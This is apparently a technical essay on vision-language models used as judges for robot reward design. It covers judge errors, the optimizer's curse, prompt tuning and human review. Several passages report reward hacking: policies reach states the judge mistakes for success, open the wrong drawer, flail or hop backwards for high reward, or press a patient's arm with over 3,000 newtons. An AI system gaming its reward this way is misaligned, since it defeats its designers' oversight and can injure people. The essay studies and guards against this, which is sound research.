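Contact force and speed are both hard to judge from pictures. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* suggests that human ratings were weaker on MuJoCo, where several tasks reward distance travelled, because speed is hard to see.

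Sampling a few frames can hide a gait. Suppose a simulator runs at 50 steps per second, a robot takes two full strides per second, and the judge receives one frame every 25 steps. Every frame shows the legs at the same point in the stride, so the robot seems to slide along with its legs still, and the judge can't distinguish a trot from a canter. ROOT's panel received video, so frame sampling can't fully explain its mistakes.

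Showing a VLM more frames at once can make its judgement less accurate. Kim, Jang and colleagues tested this in *Action- and Language-Conditioned Video Assessment for Embodied Control* (2026), using Gemini 1.5 Pro to judge an agent doing household tasks in a simulator. Their system, ALVA, combines the frames from each part of a recording into one large picture. Accuracy peaked at 20 frames per picture and then fell. They attribute the drop to the loss of detail in each frame and the difficulty of reasoning about so many at once.

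### False successes are the costlier mistake

A VLM judge can call a failed attempt a success or miss a real success. Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues studied both mistakes in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), where the VLM's verdict was the reward. They asked Qwen3-VL-8B, a small model with downloadable weights, whether a simulated robot had finished its task.

In one experiment, a robot arm had to place a nut on a peg. The agent's reward from the VLM rose during training, but the agent never completed the task. It had learned to reach states that the VLM mistook for success.

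The judge's errors on the test recordings explain why. Before any tuning, it labelled 5.3% of clips as successful when the nut was not yet on the peg, but only 0.6% when it was. A success label was therefore about nine times as likely for an unfinished attempt as for a finished one.

A VLM that recognises every success can still provide a poor reward if it also rewards failures. When the robot had to pick up a can and place it, the same VLM recognised every success but also labelled 26.1% of unfinished clips as successes. If one attempt in 100 succeeded early in training, the VLM would reward that attempt and about 26 of the failures, so only about 4% of its rewards would go to a real success.

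A search that rewrites reward code gives the agent less opportunity to exploit the judge, but choosing the highest-rated policy still favours mistakes. If 39 of 40 policies fail and the judge passes each failure 5% of the time, the chance that it passes at least one is:

```
1 − 0.95³⁹ = 86%
```

Requiring three successful rollouts would almost eliminate this risk if the errors were independent. They often aren't, because a policy that the VLM wrongly judges successful once will probably behave the same way in its other rollouts.

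### Tuning the prompt on demonstrations

Gumbsch and colleagues reduced false successes by rewriting the judge's instructions before training. Their method, Demo2Reward, starts with a few recordings of the task done correctly. It cuts each recording off at every possible point, so that most of the resulting clips show an unfinished task. A second VLM sees some of the judge's mistakes on these clips and proposes a new instruction, which replaces the old one if it scores higher:

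```
score = share of unfinished clips judged correctly
        + 0.01 · share of finished clips judged correctly
```

The small weight makes avoiding false successes far more important than recognising real ones. An instruction that makes the judge always answer "no" would score 1 out of a possible 1.01, so the researchers repeat the search ten times and keep the best instruction.

| Task | False successes, before and after | Real successes recognised, before and after |
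|---|---|---|
| Pick up a can and place it | 26.1% → 0% | 100% → 68.8% |
| Put a nut on a peg | 5.3% → 0% | 0.6% → 14.9% |
| Fit a square nut | 1.4% → 0% | 33.3% → 6.7% |
| Pull a box with a stick | 0% → 0% | 0% → 41.3% |

Tuning removed every false success on these clips, but it also made the judge miss many more real successes on the can and square nut tasks. On the other two tasks, the judge recognised more real successes than before.

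These percentages come from the same demonstrations that Demo2Reward used for tuning, so they probably overstate its accuracy on new recordings. The clips also use the earlier parts of successful attempts in place of real failures, but a robot that is still learning can fail in ways that no expert demonstration shows.

Robots learned more with the tuned judge, which is a better test of its judgement. On four Meta-World tasks, success rates rose by up to 40%. When a real robot had to put a lid on a pot, the tuned judge worked about as well as a success check based on the gripper's position. After around 100 attempts, the robot's success rate was 20% higher than with the original instruction.

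The new instructions don't always describe the task accurately. One describes a blue stick as red, because the gripper changed how the stick looked to the VLM. Another, for closing a box, requires the box to be off the table, although lifting it wasn't part of the original instruction. These details help the judge with one scene and camera but could easily fail with another.

### Adding information or training the judge

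ALVA improved its judge by adding a list of the agent's actions to the video. Kim and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro around 500 recordings from each of four household settings. The model recognised 35.5% of the successful attempts with video alone, 38.3% with time labels added, and 63.8% with both time labels and actions. When it reported success, it was right 92.3% of the time with video alone and 99.5% with time labels and actions added.

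The paper also reports that overall accuracy rose from 45.3% to 71.5%, but this number can be misleading. The other figures imply that roughly four-fifths of the recordings showed successful attempts, so a judge that always answered "success" would have been about 80% accurate but useless as a reward. Agents trained with ALVA's cautious scores still completed 57.8% of their tasks on average, compared with 75.3% when trained with the simulator's true success signal.

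Another option is to train a VLM specifically to judge robots. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) built a test from 2,831 recordings of 14 types of real robot, each with a human-checked progress score from 1 to 5. None of the 22 VLMs they tested did well across all the tasks.

Most public robot recordings show successes, so the researchers had to create examples of failure to train their own judges. They paired some videos with the wrong instruction, such as one naming a different object, and cut others off before the robot finished. The two models trained on this data, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, ranked first and fourth, ahead of much larger general-purpose models. Real robots learned better with rewards from the 8-billion-parameter model than with rewards from Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, but not as well as with rewards from people.

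A more accurate judge also tended to produce better policies. In a separate experiment on three simulated tasks, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues trained robots with judges of varying quality. The correlation between a judge's accuracy on unseen recordings and the success of the resulting policy was 0.83. Robots learned faster with judges trained to give progress scores than with judges trained to report only success or failure.

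However, their 8-billion-parameter judge did not transfer well to Meta-World. When Gumbsch and colleagues used it there as the source of reward, the trained policies solved none of the four tasks. The judge's training videos came from real robots, and the simulated scenes may have looked too different. The tasks were also hard, and even policies trained with the true success signal reached only 60–80% success.

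Xiong, Wang and colleagues found a similar limit in *PhyCritic* (2026). They trained a 7-billion-parameter VLM to compare two written answers to a question about a video, such as what a robot should do next. The model first answers the question, then uses its answer to judge the other two. Training raised its accuracy from 51.6%, barely better than guessing, to 68.0%. Without answering first, its accuracy was 64.4%.

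In *PhyCritic*, the model scored 57.4% on questions about videos of robot failures both before and after training, which included no such videos. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger general-purpose model from 2025, scored 76.6%. *PhyCritic* tests judgements of text rather than of rollouts, but the result is still a concern for reward design, where the judge must often recognise unfamiliar failures.

The rater's confidence is only a rough guide to which verdicts people should check. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, the ratings had an average error of 0.19 when the rater's confidence was high, 0.32 when it was medium and 0.27 when it was low. The differences are uncertain, but checking only the low-confidence ratings would have missed many errors.

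### When a VLM also grades the result

A mistake by the judge can distort both the search and its evaluation. RDA used different models for the two jobs, GPT-5 and GPT-4.1, but both come from OpenAI and may misread the same things. Even unrelated models share some errors if the video doesn't show the details needed for a correct judgement.

A simple model shows how this can exaggerate an improvement. Suppose each rating is the sum of the policy's true quality, an error that both judges share, and an error of each judge's own:

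```
rating during the search = quality + shared error + own error of judge 1
final rating             = quality + shared error + own error of judge 2
```

The search picks the policy with the highest first rating, which favours policies with a large shared error. The second judge then repeats that error. If all the parts are independent and normally distributed, with variances V, the share of the measured gain from selection that isn't real is:

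```
V_shared / (V_quality + V_shared)
```

If the shared error varies half as much as the true quality, one-third of the gain is an illusion.

Eureka selected its rewards by success rate, so it had less chance to benefit from errors shared by the two VLMs. Some of RDA's lead in instruction-following may therefore come from how it was measured. The size of this effect is unknown, but it can't explain RDA's success on the charger task, which the simulator checked.

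The studies of ERA-U and Gran Turismo avoid this problem, because their final measures don't come from a VLM.

ROOT used Gemini 3.1 Pro to guide its search and a separate panel of three models to rate policies, though one of the three, Gemma, also comes from Google. Sadikoglu and colleagues also asked people to compare videos of three gaits. People who had a preference chose ROOT's policies in 51–63% of comparisons, depending on the gait. For the same gaits, the panel rated ROOT's policies 0.7 to 1.5 points higher than the average of the other methods.

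## Does a policy that the judge approves do what the designer meant?

A policy that the judge approves does not always do what the designer meant. A search keeps the policy with the highest rating, and a policy can be rated highly because it behaves well or because the judge made a mistake in its favour. Even a judge that is right on average will therefore overrate the policies it selects. In the clearest failures so far, though, the fault was in a benchmark's hand-written reward, not in a VLM.

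### Picking the highest rating

Suppose a search trains eight candidates whose true quality follows a standard normal distribution, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The judge's rating is the true quality plus a random error with the same spread:

```
rating = quality + error             V_quality = V_error = 1

average best of 8 standard normal values           = 1.42
average top rating         = 1.42 · √(1 + 1)       = 2.01
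its average true quality   = 2.01 · 1 / (1 + 1)    = 1.01
```

On average, the top-rated candidate is rated about 2.0 but is worth only about 1.0. A perfect judge would pick one worth about 1.4, and a random choice would be worth 0, so the noisy judge is still useful.

The last line uses a formula from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) that multiplies the rating by the share of its variance that comes from true quality. An estimate can be unbiased for each option and still be too high for the option that looks best. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this effect the optimizer's curse.

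The calculation assumes that the judge's error on each candidate is independent of that candidate's quality and of the judge's errors on the others. Rating all eight candidates 0.5 too high doesn't change which one wins, but if the judge overrates one kind of behaviour, such as throwing the package, the search will favour it.

With 40 candidates, the winner's average rating rises to 3.1 and its average true quality to 1.5, while a perfect judge's pick would average a true quality of 2.2. A wider search still helps, although the gap between rating and true quality also grows. This result depends on the errors being normally distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when very large errors are more common, the measure can become negatively correlated with the goal, so pushing it higher makes the result worse.

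*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measures the effect outside robotics. Small language models rewrote their own instructions and kept a new version if it scored better on a set of test questions. The final score overstated accuracy on unseen questions by 13 to 20 percentage points when the set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. Testing the first and last versions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias, though single estimates were still off by about 6 points.

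In reward design, the equivalent is to record and rate new rollouts of the winning policy. This corrects for lucky rollouts and random errors, but not for a mistake the judge makes every time it sees the behaviour.

A search that keeps its current best reward until another scores higher, as ERA-U does, can also get stuck with one that was overrated by chance, because later candidates have to beat that rating. Hu and Tang call this lock-in. Their results are consistent with it, but they could not establish how much real improvement it prevents.

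### Mistakes that depend on the behaviour

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied a judge that overrates one kind of failure. A simulated robot arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, and its reward came from Robometer, a model that scores videos of robots. Training with this reward raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, from 17.2%, and the share of attempts that opened the wrong drawer by 10.9 points, from 14.1%. Training on the simulator's completion signal instead raised success by 13.9 points, while wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.6 points, which is within the margin of error.

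The same thing happened on a real robot arm. The original policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials, compared with 24.2% for the policies trained with Robometer and 10.0% for those trained with the completion signal.

Two common checks would have missed the problem. The success rate was rising, and Robometer seemed accurate, scoring a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure about 85% of the time. But most failures were easy to recognise because the robot achieved very little. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, Robometer scored the success higher only 54% of the time, barely better than guessing.

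Robometer's average scores explain why both outcomes became more common:

| Outcome before training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Opened the middle drawer | 0.64 |
| Opened the wrong drawer | 0.61 |
| All attempts, including those above | 0.32 |

When training changes a policy only slightly, an outcome becomes more frequent if it scores higher on average than the attempts it can replace. Here, opening either drawer scored far above the average attempt, so both outcomes became more frequent as they replaced weak attempts.

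Robometer supplied the reward during training and RDA's judge reviews finished policies, but selecting policies can go wrong in a similar way. Suppose a judge gives 0.9 to a gentle push, 0.6 to a throw and 0.1 to a fall. The ranking is correct, but if none of the eight candidates pushes the package, the search selects a policy that throws it and bases the next rewards on that policy. The judge's written feedback then has to correct the throwing.

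### High scores for strange movement

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* also examines whether high-scoring policies behave as people would expect. Two of the researchers rated naturalness on a five-point scale. Of 67 trained policies for walking and crawling in *HumanoidBench*, nine earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The published examples show humanoids flailing.

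Reinforcement learning often finds odd solutions, so the researchers also scripted two policies by hand. One hopped while facing backwards and the other rocked in place. Both earned about as much reference reward as the trained policies.

The walking reward combines an upright posture, a forward speed close to 1 metre per second and low effort. None of these terms requires the robot to alternate its legs or face the way it is going. The researchers compared search methods using a different score, based on average forward speed. Rocking in place scores low, but hopping backwards at the right speed could still get the maximum score.

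A more dangerous example comes from the *Assistax* benchmark (2025), in a task where a robot scratches a patient's arm. The task specifies a contact force of 3 newtons near the itch. One trained policy scored well on the reference reward but at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. The policy scored poorly on a separate reward for the patient's preferences, which users can add to the task reward.

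The human ratings come from two people, both of whom knew the study's purpose. They agreed less about naturalness (rank correlation 0.54, based on 17 clips that both rated) than about completion (0.83).

On *HumanoidBench*, 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible, which left little room for disagreement. The result for the nine high-scoring policies shows that a high reference reward did not make a policy look natural, but with ratings this uniform, it doesn't show that those nine were stranger than the rest. The problem was less common across all the benchmarks, where 11 of the 75 clips with high completion ratings (15%) had low naturalness ratings.

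### Where did each failure start?

The hopping and rocking policies are failures of the hand-written reference reward, since no VLM or generated reward was involved. The scratching policy also scored high because of a fault in the reference reward. A VLM judge given only video might have missed the problem too.

Other failures are errors by the judge. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues describe a robot that had to put a toy monkey on a towel. The last frame showed the monkey above the towel, not clearly placed on it, but Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave the attempt 5 out of 5.

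The cause of the flailing humanoids is harder to identify. Supervised searches ranked the *HumanoidBench* candidates by the reference reward, so its faults directly affected which policies they selected. RDA and ERA-U had no access to that reward. If one of their searches returned a flailing policy, the judge may have overrated it, or every other candidate may have been worse.

The instruction can also be incomplete. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* points out that task descriptions usually specify the goal but leave out much of how to achieve it. If the instruction only asks a humanoid to move forward, a judge that gives full marks to backward hopping has applied it correctly.

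| Failure | Main source | Possible correction |
|---|---|---|
| Hopping backwards or rocking in place | Reference reward | Measure the steps and the direction the robot faces |
| Pressing with over 3,000 newtons | Reference reward | Record the peak force and set a limit |
| Passing a toy that is still above the towel | Judge | Use a better model or supply the toy's height |
| Moving forward in a way nobody wanted | Vague instruction | Describe the movement and score it separately |

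### Replacing the person's comments

The Gran Turismo experiments tested the effect of replacing the person in the search with a model. The person's judgement mattered because the instruction called for good sportsmanship but did not specify how much contact between cars was acceptable.

All ten searches stayed within the limits on collisions and time off the course when a researcher commented on the best agent in each iteration. Only three of ten did when a language model's summary replaced the comments. If the change made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance about three times in 1,000.

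The VLM chose the agents in both versions, so the feedback must explain the difference. When the person gave comments but each iteration had only one reward, the VLM had nothing to choose between, and eight of ten searches stayed within the limits. The person's comments, given in at most four rounds per search, therefore did more to keep the agents within the limits than the VLM's choice among five agents.

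However, this wasn't a fair test of a model as a critic, because Ma and colleagues had told the model to stay neutral, while the person was free to criticise. A neutral summary might include the fact that the agent touched several cars while overtaking, but the model writing the next reward would have to infer whether that was too many. The person could say that the agent was too aggressive.

The person may also have known how the final agents would be evaluated, which would have made the comments more useful. A model asked for criticism might have done better. A newer model than the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used in 2025 might also have done better. The result shows that neutral descriptions were a poor replacement for a knowledgeable person's opinions, but it leaves open whether models can provide useful criticism.

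### Will better models solve the problem?

Lee and colleagues, who developed RDA, say that the VLM's short context length, high cost and imperfect understanding of visual detail limit RDA's diagnoses. They expect all three to improve as VLMs do.

A better judge would help. In the example with eight candidates, reducing the variance of the judge's error from 1 to 0.25 raises the winner's average quality from 1.0 to 1.3, close to the 1.4 a perfect judge would achieve. Better vision could also correct mistakes such as the toy above the towel.

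*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* warns against relying on current model feedback alone to oversee a system that improves itself, because the search can build on errors that the judge can't detect. The researchers had seen this risk in clips whose hidden outcomes only people noticed and in task descriptions that turned out to be wrong.

They also suggest that stronger reward-writing models could make the problem worse. If the score doesn't measure naturalness, a better search may find more ways to raise it with unnatural movement. They did not test this hypothesis by varying the models.

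These two views are compatible because they mostly concern different failures. Better VLMs should make fewer errors in interpreting what is visible, but they can't measure a force that isn't recorded in the images or the data, or determine which of two acceptable styles the designer prefers. A more capable model could detect that information is missing and request it, but only if the system allows a judge to answer "can't tell" and treats that answer differently from a low score.

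### Can the judge see the outcome?

For each part of the instruction, a designer can identify the evidence that would show it had been met. In the package task, a side view can show whether the hands are on the box, but gentleness also depends on force and speed. The judge needs measurements of both, including their peaks, because an average over 500 steps can hide one violent shove.

The next step is to test the judge on failures that matter. Luo and colleagues propose a check that takes place before training on a learned reward:

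1. Record attempts by the initial policy.
2. Label each one as a success, the failure of concern or another failure.
3. Score all the attempts with the judge.
4. Compare the average score for the failure of concern with the average for the attempts it could replace.

If the failure scores higher, training will probably make it more common. The check was correct in all nine studies, including seven where the prediction came before training. It needed labels for 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 attempts in a single training run.

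The check can also show whether a correction works. For the drawer task, the researchers took the simulator's record of each attempt, put every object the instruction didn't mention back in its original place, and rendered the pictures again. Attempts that had opened the wrong drawer now appeared to have achieved nothing, and their average score fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new average of 0.27 for all attempts. Training with these scores raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9.

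A reward search could adapt this check by labelling the rollouts from its first iteration. Eight policies with three rollouts each give 24 clips, enough to reveal a large error, such as the judge rating every throw highly. Because the search selects finished policies instead of training directly on the ratings, the result would be a warning rather than a precise forecast.

### Is the final evaluator independent?

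The final evaluation should use new rollouts and a measure that was not used in the search. A second VLM offers only partial protection because it can make the same errors as the first. Simulator measurements and human ratings fail in different ways, so agreement between them is stronger evidence.

The scratching policy, for example, had a high reference reward, and its problem showed up only in two other measures, the contact force and the patient-preference reward. A designer who added the preference reward to the search would probably get gentler policies, but would need another measure for the final check.

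If a team runs ten searches and keeps the policy with the best final score, that score may overstate how good the policy is, because the team used it to choose the policy. The team should test the chosen policy again on new rollouts before reporting its performance.

### Which clips should people review?

The winning policies are the best ones for people to review first, because selection favours policies that the judge has overrated. In a search with five iterations and three rollouts per policy, reviewing the winner of each iteration means watching only 15 clips. It is better to review each winner during the search than at the end, because the next rewards build on it.

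Reviewers should next check clips in which the rating and the measurements disagree, such as a highly rated clip of a policy that never passes the success check, or a "gentle" push with a large spike in force. The disagreement doesn't show which one is wrong, since a humanoid hopping backwards might have an excellent speed score and deserve its low rating.

Stated confidence is less useful for choosing clips. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tentatively suggests reviewing every rating made without high confidence, not only the low-confidence ones. But a confident rating can be wrong, so it shouldn't exempt a winner from review.

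People also need to watch a random sample that includes rejected policies, because reviewing only approved policies can reveal the judge's false approvals but not its false rejections. The sample has to be fairly large to rule out frequent mistakes. If the judge is wrong about 10% of clips, a random sample of 30 will contain no mistakes about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰), and a sample of 10 will contain none about 35% of the time.
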